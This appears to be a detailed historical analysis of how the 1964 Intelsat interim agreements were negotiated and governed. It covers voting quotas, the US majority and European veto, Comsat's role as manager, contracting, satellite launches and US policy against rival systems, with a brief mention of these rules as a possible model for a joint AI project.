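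The American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva on 15 June. Slotten's dates place the meeting between two rounds of talks in London, on 12–13 and 18–20 June, where the Americans were settling terms with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* reports that nobody had yet mentioned the European talks to the Soviet side. The Soviet delegates objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic and asked why television counted for so little. They had an obvious reason to object, since a country whose long-distance calls mostly stayed within its borders would have had a small share. They also complained that the Interim Committee could impose harsh terms on countries that joined after the first six months. Chayes answered that this would violate both the agreements and American law. The Americans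 ended by explaining why it was "inevitable" that the country that had pioneered the technology should have the main influence in the early years.

Since the first talks in 1962, the United States had held that the Soviet Union should be free to join but should not be able to hold up the system. Chayes's timing left Moscow free to join only in a narrow sense, since it could just accept or reject terms that other countries had almost finished writing. It stayed out, and set up a rival system seven years later.

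### The last disputes

Comsat was still the hardest party to persuade. The American delegation had an unusual arrangement in which officials spoke on the agreement between governments and John Johnson, a former NASA general counsel who had joined Comsat, spoke on the agreement between operators. Shortly before a drafting session in London, Welch announced that Comsat would not send Johnson unless he headed the delegation. The State Department happened to be reviewing the document that Comsat had to file before it could sell shares. Carter, Chayes and Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department drafted a comment to the securities regulator saying that there was no prospect of any international agreement because Comsat refused to continue the talks. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave in. Carter dated this to June, but the shares went on sale on 2 June, so it probably happened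 in the spring.

Colino told Seavey about a closer call in June, when some of Comsat's temporary directors wanted to wait until shareholders had elected a board before approving the agreed text. The government flew directors in on National Guard planes to make up a quorum, and Welch told Charyk that the two of them would get the agreements approved or resign. Colino was not in the room and was repeating what others had told him. Carter, who by Colino's account was sitting outside the door, did not mention the episode in his own interview.

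Nineteen countries attended the final conference in Washington in July. The agreements opened for signature on 20 August. A legal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), lists what appear to be the first eleven signatories: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Spain, Vatican City, Canada, Japan and Australia.

### What made it quick, and what was left for later

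The Americans already knew many of the people they needed. Leonard Jaffe of NASA told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat's participants had first come together in NASA's cooperative satellite programme. Comsat could also say it did not need anyone's money, because its share sale had raised enough to pay for the whole system. Carter called this partly a negotiating ploy. Comsat could build the satellites alone, but without European traffic they would have had "no economic viability". The threat to go ahead alone was therefore weaker than it looked, though it probably discouraged the Europeans from stalling.

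Comsat's failure to divide the Europeans may also have helped. Ortona had to reconcile the European governments' positions himself, and the Americans then had a single European text to compare with their own, with the differing passages in brackets. Negotiating separately with each country would surely have taken longer.

Writing two agreements dealt with the rivalry between diplomats and telephone officials, which was much the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Foreign ministries could sign the political principles, while Comsat and the telephone administrations signed the financial and operating rules. Carter thought the main benefit was psychological, because there was "something for everybody to sign".

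The negotiators saved time mostly by leaving the hardest questions for later. They did not decide whether Intelsat would become a permanent organization with its own staff, or how long an American company would run it. The Europeans had also asked for a regular meeting that would have no power to decide anything but would let every country speak on equal terms, and Welch refused. Carter came to think this was a mistake, because such a meeting would have let members air their complaints, and much of the later negotiation was about the lack of one.

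The deadline was weak. Members had promised to hold a conference and to aim for permanent terms by 1970, but under Article XV the interim agreements stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. If the talks ran late, Comsat would remain the manager and the United States would keep its majority. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

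## How did the voting rules give the United States control, and what could the others block?

Intelsat's members ran the satellites under the temporary terms for eight and a half years. Each signatory paid a fixed percentage of the cost of the space segment, owned that percentage of it and cast that percentage of the votes. The agreements call this percentage a quota. The UK Foreign Office's text gives the opening quotas of the nineteen countries at the Washington conference. They fall into two groups, because a country needed at least 1.5 percent for a seat of its own on the Interim Committee:

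| Could sit alone | Quota (%) | Had to share a seat | Quota (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Belgium | 1.1 |
| Britain | 8.4 | Spain | 1.1 |
| France | 6.1 | Netherlands | 1.0 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | Sweden | 0.7 |
| Canada | 3.75 | Denmark | 0.4 |
| Australia | 2.75 | Norway | 0.4 |
| Italy | 2.2 | Portugal | 0.4 |
| Japan | 2.0 | Ireland | 0.35 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | Austria | 0.2 |
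| | | Vatican City | 0.05 |

These shares add up to exactly 100 percent. Forethought's 2025 report gives the American share as 60.1 percent, probably because someone swapped two digits. The difference matters because newcomers' quotas could reach 17 percent in all, which would have reduced an American share of 60.1 percent to 49.9 percent and ended the US majority. The actual share of 61.0 percent could fall only to 50.6 percent. The report also gives the minimum as 50.5 percent, which is inconsistent with a starting share of 60.1 percent.

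### From telephone calls to votes

The negotiators based each country's quota on its expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted. As Forethought points out, this raised the American figure because of calls to places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Counting calls also gave Switzerland the same quota as Japan, though Japan's population was many times larger.

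The agreements list the resulting quotas but give no formula for them, and they did not adjust quotas to actual use. A quota changed mainly when members joined or left, or when some of them declined to pay for spending beyond the first $200 million. By 1969, quotas and use differed so much that a proposal in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) called for periodic adjustment to stop the "continued growth of such disequilibrium". Forethought describes the votes as based on usage, but under the interim agreements they were based on usage only as originally forecast.

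### Who sat on the Committee

Nine founders qualified for their own seats. Any of the other ten could share a seat if their combined quotas reached 1.5 percent. The ten had 5.7 percent in total, enough for three shared seats, so the founders could fill at most twelve seats. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together had exactly 1.5 percent, as did Spain and Portugal, so the negotiators probably considered seats as well as telephone calls when they set the smaller quotas.

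Later members found it harder to get a seat. From early 1966, the Committee admitted small countries at 0.05 percent each, regardless of how little they expected to use the satellites, according to Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of US government position papers. Thirty countries with that share would have had to combine to get one seat. Thirteen Arab countries had combined to get one. By November 1968, the organization had 63 members and the Committee had 18 seats.

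Only signatories represented on the Committee could vote, so a country with neither its own seat nor a place in a group had no vote. A member or group already on the Committee kept its seat even if its quota fell below 1.5 percent because new countries joined.

### What the United States could decide alone

Article V required the Committee to try first to agree unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast could decide any matter that the article did not list as an exception. The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote by itself, since its eighteen partners had only 39 points between them.

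These ordinary matters included some important decisions. The general standards for earth stations were on the list of exceptions, but the Committee approved each station and allotted satellite capacity among them by ordinary vote. No station could use the satellites without that approval, so on paper the United States could have refused another country's earth station over the objections of every other member.

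The same rule weakened the Committee's control over its manager, Comsat. Comsat had to follow the Committee's general policies and specific instructions, but it also cast the American votes, so the Committee could not give it an ordinary instruction that it voted against. The American government had some say in how Comsat voted. In papers from the US State Department (1968), an official recommends that Comsat "be instructed to vote" for limiting a proposed assembly to Intelsat members.

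The main check on ordinary decisions was the quorum. A meeting was valid only if the representatives present together held at least 8.5 points more than the largest member, which in 1964 meant 69.5 points. The United States therefore could not meet alone and pass decisions. But Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so if all three attended with the United States, the Europeans could not prevent a meeting by staying away.

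### The fourteen exceptions

Article V lists fourteen matters that required more than a simple majority. Five concerned money: budgets, charges for using the satellites, adjustments to accounts, contributions beyond the original estimate, and Comsat's fee as manager. Four concerned the system itself: the type of satellite, contracts worth more than $500,000, launches, and the general standards for earth stations. Three dealt with the quotas of new members, the financial terms for countries that joined late, and withdrawals. The last two were the Committee's rules of procedure and amendments to the Special Agreement.

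To pass any of these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. The United States was not named in the rule, but it was by far the largest member. In August 1964 it had 61 points, which put the threshold at 73.5. Its partners could not reach that without it, so it had a veto, but it also needed at least 12.5 points from them to pass anything on the list.

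These are some of the combinations it could have tried with the original quotas:

| Partners voting with the United States | Points they add | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
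| Britain, Canada and Australia | 14.9 | Yes | Yes |

The fifteen European signatories had 30.5 points. Without them, the United States and its three non-European allies had 69.5, four short of the threshold. A united Europe could therefore block any of the fourteen matters, at least at first.

The Europeans could block a proposal only if those who sided with Washington had less than four points between them. Italy and Belgium had 3.3 points together, so the veto would have survived if both had done so. It would not have survived if any one of Britain, France or West Germany had. The continental countries could not block a proposal supported by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The European governments had negotiated as a bloc, and their veto depended on their continuing to vote as one.

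Only votes in favour counted towards the threshold, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against. This probably mattered most in the first months. Seven European governments, including those of France, Italy and Switzerland, had signed subject to approval at home and did not give notice of that approval until 1965. Until then, they could send observers, individually or jointly, who could speak but not vote. The seven held 12 of Europe's 30.5 points, so the Americans had fewer partners who could supply the 12.5 points they needed.

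After the Committee recommended an amendment to the Special Agreement, two-thirds of the signatories also had to approve it, with each counting once regardless of its quota. With the original nineteen members, that meant thirteen approvals, of which the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan could supply four. Even with two-thirds support, no amendment could impose a new financial obligation on a member without its consent.

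### What happened after sixty days

The threshold fell for four of the fourteen matters if the Committee had not approved a proposal within sixty days. Supporters of a type of satellite, a budget category, a particular contract or a launch then needed only 8.5 points beyond the largest member's vote. In those cases, the United States could win with Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support.

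Forethought concludes that this rule kept the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently. The figures support that reading, since Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly the 8.5 points the United States needed from its partners. No single partner had enough, since even Britain, the largest, held only 8.4. If all of Europe was opposed, Canada, Australia and Japan all had to agree, so Japan could stop the decision with its two points.

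But Forethought doesn't mention that the lower threshold applied only to the satellites planned for 1965 and to the system meant to give basic global coverage by late 1967. For the choice of satellite type, it applied only to the 1967 system. The threshold stayed at 12.5 points for later improvements and for the other ten matters on the list, however long the Committee argued.

Under the original quotas, a united Europe could delay the first global system for sixty days but could not stop it. It could indefinitely block a change in charges, Comsat's fee or the next generation of satellites.

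This division suited both sides' aims in 1964. A long deadlock over the first system would have hurt the Americans more than the Europeans, because the Americans were in a hurry. The sixty-day rule prevented such a deadlock. Early Bird was even better protected from delay, because the Committee had to accept the contracts that Comsat had already signed. Once the first system was in place, the Americans had less reason to fear delay, and the Europeans could expect to have more to sell.

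### How newcomers changed the sums

Article XII limited newcomers to 17 percent, a figure evidently chosen to keep the American share above half. If newcomers had received just over 18 percent, the United States would have lost its majority.

The founders' quotas shrank as new members joined, but the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 points did not. This gradually weakened the European veto. If newcomers held a fraction *n* of all the votes, Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 × (1 − *n*) points, and the newcomers had 100 × *n*. If all of them voted with the United States, they supplied the 12.5 points once

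8.5 × (1 − *n*) + 100 × *n* = 12.5

which gives *n* = 4 ÷ 91.5, or about 4.4 percent. From then on, the United States could pass any of the fourteen matters without a single European vote, and without waiting sixty days.

| Newcomers' share (%) | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan | The three allies plus newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 | 30.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4.4 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
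| 12.5 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| 17 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 7.1 | 24.1 |

Once the newcomers' share reached 12.5 percent, they could give the United States the extra votes it needed without support from any other founder. These figures assume that every newcomer had joined a group with a seat and that they all agreed, so in practice the European veto would have lasted somewhat longer.

The newcomers almost certainly passed 4.4 percent before the interim period ended. The founders could fill at most twelve seats, and the Committee had eighteen by late 1968, so at least six seats must have depended on newcomers' quotas. Six seats required about nine percentage points of quota. The smallest founders could have contributed 1.2 points after filling their own three seats, which leaves the newcomers with roughly 7 percent or more. Once the newcomers passed 4.4 percent, the European veto depended on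 whether enough of them voted with Europe.

Newcomers might well have opposed the United States on some questions. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, some people argued in 1968 that if the Americans insisted on keeping their veto, they would alienate the Latin American members as well as the Europeans. On other questions, newcomers had reasons to agree with Washington, which wanted a single global system. In a speech reproduced in *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Malaysia's delegate pleaded with developing countries to reject regional satellite systems, because these would take the profitable traffic and leave poor countries to carry the cost of the global one.

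Newcomers could also strengthen Europe's position. As soon as any joined, Canada, Australia and Japan together fell below 8.5 points. If the newcomers then sided with Europe, together they could block even the decisions that the sixty-day rule was meant to protect. The founders had limited newcomers to a small share of the votes but made that share decisive whenever the Americans and the Europeans disagreed. Forethought considers these rules a plausible model for a joint AI project. Anyone who copied them for one would have to decide whether to lower the threshold as quotas shrank.

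### Did the votes matter if members rarely voted?

According to Forethought, most of the Committee's decisions were unanimous. Forethought gives no count of the votes or of the times the sixty-day rule applied, so it is hard to know how often the United States used its majority or the Europeans used their veto.

The records from 1968 and 1969 show that the Committee did not always agree. It unanimously recommended that the permanent organization have an assembly, a governing body and a management body, as Switzerland's delegate noted in *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*. But when it discussed in November 1968 who should sit in the assembly, members were about equally divided between seating the operators and letting each government choose. According to a US delegation paper in *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials*, only a "substantial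 majority" supported another recommendation, on legal privileges for the organization. These examples come from a report that had to represent "all shades of opinion", so members lost little by disagreeing openly. The examples are weaker evidence of how the Committee handled a contract or a budget.

Unanimity also does not show that the members had equal influence. The 1964 conference had taken no votes either, which, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, required agreement, or at least the "willingness of those thought to be in the minority to be silent". A member that was sure to lose a vote had little reason to force one, and on ordinary matters any member that disagreed with the United States was sure to lose.

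The partners had some influence on the fourteen listed matters for the same reason. Comsat prepared the budgets and recommended the type of satellite, and if it expected the Europeans to refuse a proposal, it had a reason to change it before the meeting. The Committee would then decide unanimously, and the decision would look like American control even though it contained a concession. Finding out how often this happened would require comparing Comsat's first drafts with what the Committee approved.

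In at least one recorded concession, the Committee began admitting small countries at 0.05 percent after what the American papers call their "continued urging" for more than token membership. The terms for countries joining late were a listed matter, so the United States could not have made this change alone. The countries that gained from it had almost no votes, which suggests that persistence could sometimes win changes they lacked the votes to force. But the extra fraction of a percent for each small country took very little from the larger members.

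The governments clearly thought formal power mattered. In October 1968, the countries of the European Conference on Satellite Communications proposed that no country, and no combination of the two or three largest investors, should be able to "prevent or impose a decision" through weighted votes. When Belgium later considered the permanent treaty, a paper of its Chamber of Representatives listed the end of the American veto in the Interim Committee among the main changes.

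American officials valued the veto too, but mainly for what they could get in exchange for it. By November 1968 they had concluded that they could not keep it in a permanent agreement. Some wanted a concession in return, equivalent to a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years. If the veto had to go, *INTELSAT Conference Issues* favored a rule that no one or two members could block a decision, rather than a cut in the American vote, because the rule would preserve the country's power to get decisions passed. The paper did not expect the United States to lose much under this rule, because on any important question it could almost certainly find two or more members unwilling to overrule it.

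## What did members pay, and what did they receive?

A member's quota set both its share of the costs and its vote. The founders planned to spend $200 million on designing, building and launching the satellites, so the United States owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million (8.4 percent) and Vatican City $100,000. Members held "undivided" shares of the space segment, in the wording of the UK Foreign Office's text, so no member owned a particular satellite, and if one failed, they all lost money in proportion to their shares.

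Each founding member first paid its share of what Comsat had already spent and expected to spend in the next six months, with interest. After that, the Committee called for money as bills came due. A member that paid late owed 6 percent interest, and after three months it lost its rights. If the total was going to exceed $300 million, all the signatories had to meet before the Committee could decide anything.

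Members' payments stayed well below that limit in the first four years. The Office of Telecommunications Management (1968) estimated Intelsat's investment at $109.4 million on 1 January 1969. Its table has no line for Early Bird, so members had presumably paid somewhat more. Much of the gap probably arose because the original estimate was made when Intelsat might still have needed a large fleet of medium-altitude satellites.

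### Charges and returns

Members also paid for the circuits they used, at a rate set by the Committee. The rate had to cover the cost of the satellites over their working lives, a return on the members' capital, and running costs. The Committee spent the portion for running costs on operations and credited the rest to members according to their quotas. The agreement provided for "adequate compensation for use of capital" but did not specify a rate of return.

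An example with invented totals shows how this worked. Suppose that charges brought in $30 million in a year, of which $20 million was for capital and $10 million for operations. Britain's credit would be 8.4 percent of $20 million, or $1.68 million, however little or much it used the satellites. Its charges would depend on its use:

| Britain's share of all use | Charges ($m) | Credit ($m) | Result ($m) |
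|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.50 | 1.68 | Receives 0.18 |
| 8.4% | 2.52 | 1.68 | Pays 0.84 |
| 12% | 3.60 | 1.68 | Pays 1.92 |

If Britain's use matched its quota, it would end up paying only its share of the running costs. If it used more, it would be paying the other members for capital they had put up.

Members' quotas were bound to diverge from their actual use of the system. The quotas were based on traffic forecasts which, according to a US proposal of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, could not take proper account of television or of places getting modern communications for the first time. The United States wanted to recalculate the quotas every year.

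Intelsat also served non-members, so a country could use the satellites without investing. Yet according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, almost all members had at some time wanted a larger investment share. They may have wanted the votes or a better claim to contracts as much as the financial return.

Returns seem to have come slowly, judging by Comsat's accounts. Comsat reported losing money on satellite operations until the last quarter of 1967, and it had a net income only because it had invested its spare cash. It paid its first dividend in October 1970, 12.5 cents on a share that had cost $20, which is an annual yield of 2.5 percent at four payments a year. Other members' results may have differed, because Comsat had American business and costs of its own.

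### Comsat's two jobs

Comsat owned most of the system and managed it. It advised the Committee on budgets and satellites, chose the contractors, signed contracts in its own name and operated the system. Members paid their contributions and charges to Comsat, which recovered its costs as manager and received a fee it negotiated with the Committee.

Under the original quotas, Comsat paid 61 cents of every dollar Intelsat spent, so it had good reason to avoid waste. But it gained from the fee it received, because if the Committee agreed to $1 million, Comsat would in effect pay $610,000 to itself and collect $390,000 from its partners. Comsat also had American shareholders and customers, and the US government could tell it how to vote, so its partners had to trust that its advice on a satellite was based on Intelsat's interests.

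Members had some protection, since they could inspect Comsat's books and the Committee could correct its accounts. They could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, although Comsat had to agree to the ones the Committee picked. But few members could have drawn up an alternative plan for the system. The Office of Telecommunications Management reviewed the Committee's papers and noted approvingly that the substantive proposals on spending and programmes had come from Comsat.

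The office was less impressed by Comsat's long-range planning. In September 1968, Comsat gave the Committee a launch schedule running to 1974, which did not answer several questions Britain had asked in July. French and British papers from that summer also conflicted sharply with Comsat's plans for the next few years. The office thought Comsat's paper fell far short of a meaningful long-range plan, and feared that governments would negotiate permanent terms without one.

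It also warned that Comsat's double role, together with American views on voting and charges, gave the US position "appearances of 'domination'" to other nations. By then, some members wanted an international secretariat to manage the system. France suggested keeping Comsat for technical work and giving policy and finance to a secretariat. The United States wanted Comsat to remain manager, at least for the time being, and to hire qualified people from other member countries. Comsat eventually lost the role as a result of the dispute.

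### Who built the satellites

European governments wanted work for their own industries. Under Article X of the main agreement, the Committee and Comsat were to buy "the best equipment and services at the best price". When bids were comparable in quality, delivered price and timing, the Committee and Comsat were also to try to spread the work among member countries in rough proportion to their quotas. The same principle applied to major subcontracts. Even if every bid had been comparable, American firms would have received about 61 percent of the work under the original quotas.

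In practice, a firm that had never built a communications satellite would have struggled to submit a bid comparable to one from Hughes. The contracting rules did not cover Early Bird, which Comsat had already ordered from Hughes. Hughes also won the contract for the second-generation satellites, Intelsat II, and TRW, also American, won Intelsat III. Three firms, all American, made formal proposals for Intelsat IV, and Hughes won again. NASA handled the launches. Pelton (2025) names only American makers, Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace, among Intelsat's suppliers from the late 1960s to the 1980s.

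Other countries' firms took part as subcontractors. The Office of Telecommunications Management reports that the $72 million Intelsat IV contract reserved at least $19.4 million, or 27 percent, for equipment and services from other partners. These partners held at least 39 percent of the quotas, so a proportional division would have given them at least $28 million. The office gives no comparable figure for the earlier satellites, but Comsat's history singles out the Intelsat IV contract for its "extensive foreign participation", which suggests that the earlier contracts had less.

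American officials knew that the partners were dissatisfied. The office wrote that the stronger partners had "a genuine desire" to depend less on American technology, and that American aerospace firms were encouraging them in the hope of foreign contracts. It replied that Intelsat existed to provide the cheapest possible service, not to subsidize any one nation's industry. Members without an aerospace industry probably agreed. But a year earlier, the United States itself had said that every member wanted a share in research and manufacturing "to the extent of its capability", and in 1967 most of that capability was American.

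Members also received access to technical knowledge. Contractors normally had to disclose to the Committee any inventions and technical data that came directly from work for Intelsat. Any member, or any firm in its territory, could then use them without paying royalties. If using them also required something the contractor already owned, the Committee would try to secure the right to use it on "fair and reasonable terms". For work under earlier contracts, including Early Bird, Comsat promised only its best efforts to obtain these rights.

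These rights had two large gaps. The free use covered only equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and control stations, so a European firm could not freely use the knowledge in a rival system. It could use the knowledge to bid for Intelsat's next contract, but it would have to compete with the company that had made the invention. The rights also excluded everything to do with rockets, which had some logic because members did not share the cost of developing rockets, beyond adapting them for Intelsat. But rockets were what the Europeans most obviously lacked, and they learned nothing about them by paying for launches.

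### From Early Bird to global coverage

Intelsat quickly did well as a telephone service. NASA launched the Early Bird satellite on 6 April 1965, and it began commercial service on 28 June. It could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, which raised transatlantic telephone capacity by nearly two-thirds. Its designers had planned for 18 months of service, but according to Comsat (1969), it worked for 42 months with "100 percent reliability" before its retirement in January 1969.

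Each generation carried more, as Comsat's history and the Office of Telecommunications Management record:

| Satellite | Maker | First regular service | Telephone circuits each | Launches to end of 1972 | Entered regular service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird (Intelsat I) | Hughes | June 1965 | 240 | 1 | 1 |
| Intelsat II | Hughes | January 1967 | 240 | 4 | 3 |
| Intelsat III | TRW | Around the end of 1968 | 1,200 | 8 | 5 |
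| Intelsat IV | Hughes | March 1971 | About 5,000 | 4 | 4 |

Intelsat II carried no more calls than Early Bird, but unlike Early Bird it had multiple access, which let several ground stations use the satellite at once. Thirteen of the seventeen satellites entered regular service, a better result than the 50 percent launch failure rate Murphy assumed in 1962.

The American government helped by being a customer. NASA needed links for the Apollo moon programme and could have had its own satellites, but it leased circuits from Intelsat. Comsat ordered Intelsat II largely to meet that demand, and full-time service over the Pacific began in January 1967, earlier than the founders had planned.

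The members had aimed for global coverage in the second half of 1967, but Comsat did not sign the Intelsat III contract until June 1966, with the first launch planned for 1968. That launch failed in September 1968, when the rocket veered off course and the range safety officer destroyed it. Intelsat achieved global coverage on 1 July 1969, after Comsat moved a satellite from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean. Nineteen days later, its satellites carried pictures of the moon landing around the world.

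Satellite use grew faster than sceptics in the early 1960s might have expected. The Office of Telecommunications Management put it at 31 percent of capacity in 1965 and 70 percent in 1968. Television transmissions grew from 41 hours in 1965 to 554 in the first ten months of 1968. When Early Bird entered service, the network had only four earth stations, in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. By the end of 1968 it had 23 stations in 14 countries, and another 22 antennas opened in 1969. By February 1973, 49 countries had stations, which also relayed calls for more than 30 other countries.

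Prices also fell, although the carriers' customers paid well above the wholesale price. Comsat first charged American carriers $4,200 a month ($50,400 a year) for a half-circuit to Western Europe, the American half of a two-way link, and cut this to $45,600 a year in April 1967. The Office of Telecommunications Management attributes these charges to Intelsat, but the first matches Comsat's own tariff exactly. The carriers leased the same half-circuit to their customers for $96,000 a year in 1965 and $72,000 a year in October 1968.

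A complete circuit, including the European half, cost about $240,000 a year in November 1965 and $169,000 three years later. The European half was still the more expensive one, at about $97,000 of the later total. Carriers charged the same whether a line went by cable or satellite, so it is unclear from these figures how much satellites contributed to the fall. A call from New York to London cost $12 before Early Bird and $5 or less by 1978, according to Comsat (1978). The Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* says that Intelsat cut its own rates a dozen times in its first twenty years.

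### Helping poorer countries connect

For a small country, joining Intelsat cost much less than using it. A quota as small as Vatican City's cost $100,000, while an earth station cost several million dollars.

President Johnson took up this problem in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342*, issued on 4 March 1966, which directed officials to encourage "selected less-developed countries" to build earth stations. The State Department and the Agency for International Development, which ran American foreign aid, would choose the countries, and the State Department would report by 1 July. Officials were mainly to persuade countries to build stations "out of their own resources". Johnson ruled out special funds, so any American help had to come from existing aid budgets. He also told American agencies to send their own traffic through the system where cost and security allowed.

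By the end of 1968, Comsat had studied likely traffic and the economics of an earth station for 39 developing countries, free of charge. It had also helped almost a dozen governments plan and buy stations, including those of Chile, Pakistan, Thailand and Yugoslavia. The contracts for this help typically lasted two years and cost each country $150,000 to $200,000, and Comsat made no profit on them. In May 1966, two months after the memorandum, engineers and officials from around the world came to Washington for two weeks of lectures on earth stations.

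The larger sums came as loans. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, approved $35.8 million in credits for stations in Brazil, Chile, South Korea, Morocco, Pakistan, Spain and Thailand. The borrowers paid 6 percent interest, and most had eight years to repay, starting about two years after the station was finished. American firms supplied stations to at least four of the seven. Spain received a fifth of the money, though it was not among the countries most in need.

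The memorandum probably did little to bring this about. The Office of Telecommunications Management describes the loans and technical help without connecting them to the memorandum. Comsat had its own reason to help, since every new station would bring traffic to satellites in which it was the largest owner, and it attributed the rush of station building in 1969 to the Intelsat III satellites. By early 1973, Senegal, Madagascar, India, Peru and Ecuador all had stations, as did Nicaragua, through a joint venture in which Comsat owned 49 percent.

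## How did the United States discourage rival systems, and with what result?

American officials were glad to help other countries build earth stations but much less willing to help with satellites and rockets, because a country with both could run its own system. On 15 September 1965, eleven weeks after Early Bird began commercial service, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, informed the relevant departments of a new policy on the subject in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy 1965).

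The United States adopted a policy of refusing help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellites. A government that wanted American satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules. James O'Connell, the President's telecommunications adviser, had proposed the policy. In May he had written to the White House about European resentment of the American monopoly and the risk that American firms would help foreigners build competing systems.

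### What officials could refuse

Bundy's successor, Walt Rostow (1967), issued a new version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, on 12 July. It set two conditions for a refusal: the technology had to be critical to building communications satellites, and officials had to determine that the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. The same limits applied to launches, even of experimental satellites.

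| Officials could refuse | The policy did not apply to |
|---|---|
| Complete satellites and rockets, and their parts | Earth stations |
| Detailed engineering drawings | General descriptions of spacecraft and systems |
| Production methods and equipment | Ordinary scientific and technical publications |
| Launches | Technical data that Intelsat's members had a right to see |

"Critical" meant critical in time, quality or cost, so officials could withhold a part even if a European firm could make it, as long as doing so would take longer or cost more.

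The United States enforced its policy mainly through export licences. American firms already needed a licence from the State Department to export anything on the Munitions List, which included military equipment, and one from the Commerce Department for other controlled goods. Interested agencies reviewed each request and could look beyond the application to the buyer's real intentions and deny the licence. Around 1969, for example, the State Department let the rocket maker Martin Marietta negotiate to launch regional satellites for foreign customers, but not satellites with worldwide reach that might compete with Comsat. It is hard to know how many sales the policy prevented, because firms that expected a refusal had little reason to apply.

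The 1967 version was a little softer than the original. It began with a commitment to international cooperation and now stated that the United States "may decline" to help. NASA had pushed for a change. Its head, James Webb, called the restrictions a "political irritant", and the agency had almost nothing left to offer that the Europeans wanted. Officials had also begun to think that regional systems, each serving a group of neighbouring countries, were inevitable. Edward Welsh of the Space Council expected Intelsat to break up if such systems developed outside it. Officials now aimed to draw regional systems into Intelsat, where the United States could still influence them.

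Rockets raised a separate problem, because they could also carry nuclear warheads. An order of April 1964 restricted American help with France's nuclear missiles. But in August 1966 the United States offered to sell rockets and parts to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which was building a civilian rocket called Europa. American officials hoped ELDO would absorb money and engineers that might otherwise go into national missile programmes. The offer had the usual condition that any communications satellites must comply with the Intelsat agreements. When ELDO later asked NASA to comment on its designs for more powerful upper stages, NASA avoided doing so.

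### Symphonie asks for a launch

In June 1967, France and West Germany agreed to merge their national projects and build an experimental geostationary satellite, Symphonie. They split the cost and the industrial work equally, according to the French website AAAR (2014), and had equal numbers on both governing committees. The contrast with Intelsat, where the United States had begun with a 61 percent share, was very likely deliberate. The two governments hoped Symphonie would give their firms an advantage when Europe ordered its own communications satellites, and strengthen their own position when Intelsat's members renegotiated its terms.

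The plan was to launch Symphonie in 1970 on an improved version of the Europa rocket. Europa had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. The French stage failed on its first two flights, in August and December 1967, and in 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA for two launches.

NASA replied at the end of October that it would launch the satellites for a fee if the three countries could agree that the satellites were experimental. Any later operational use would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The first French reaction was mild. *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (O'Malley and O'Connell, 1968) includes a telegram from the American embassy in Paris, which reported that a French foreign ministry official was pleased that the reply was favourable but regretted that "experimental" seemed to exclude regular government traffic.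 Robert Aubinière, who ran the French space agency, CNES, personally thought the reply was good.

According to a later account based partly on a 1991 interview with Aubinière, Symphonie's directors took the reply as a refusal to launch any European satellite that was more than experimental. Both versions may be true, since someone could welcome the offer of two launches and still dislike what it implied for a third. But the outrage seems to have grown afterwards. The embassy also doubted that France had decided what Symphonie was for. French officials had spoken of television relays, telephone calls, educational broadcasts, and links with Africa, South America and Quebec.

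### Canada's domestic satellite

In the autumn of 1968 Canada was also seeking an American launch, for a satellite to serve its own territory. O'Connell advised against promising one before the conference on Intelsat's permanent terms in early 1969. No country could set up a separate system without a launch, he wrote, so this was "the one area" where the United States could protect Intelsat. He warned that if it agreed to launch a Canadian satellite outside Intelsat, the French would immediately ask for the same. If the Americans then said that only domestic satellites qualified, the French would reply that the Canadians and Americans had rigged the rules.

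NASA launched Canada's satellite, Anik A1, in November 1972. A domestic satellite took little of Intelsat's international traffic, and the 1971 treaty treated such satellites more leniently than regional ones. Still, O'Connell had accurately predicted the French complaint. Satellites compete best with cables over long distances, so the right to a domestic satellite was worth much more to Canada than to France or Belgium. Europeans needed satellites that served several countries, and these required Intelsat's approval.

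### Launches in return for joining the shuttle programme

In October 1969, the new head of NASA, Thomas Paine, invited the Europeans to join the programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. It was to include a reusable space shuttle, a space station, and a "tug" to carry satellites from the shuttle to higher orbits. Two months earlier, Paine had told President Nixon that if Europe could be persuaded to give up its "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" rocket, the money would be free for cooperation with the United States.

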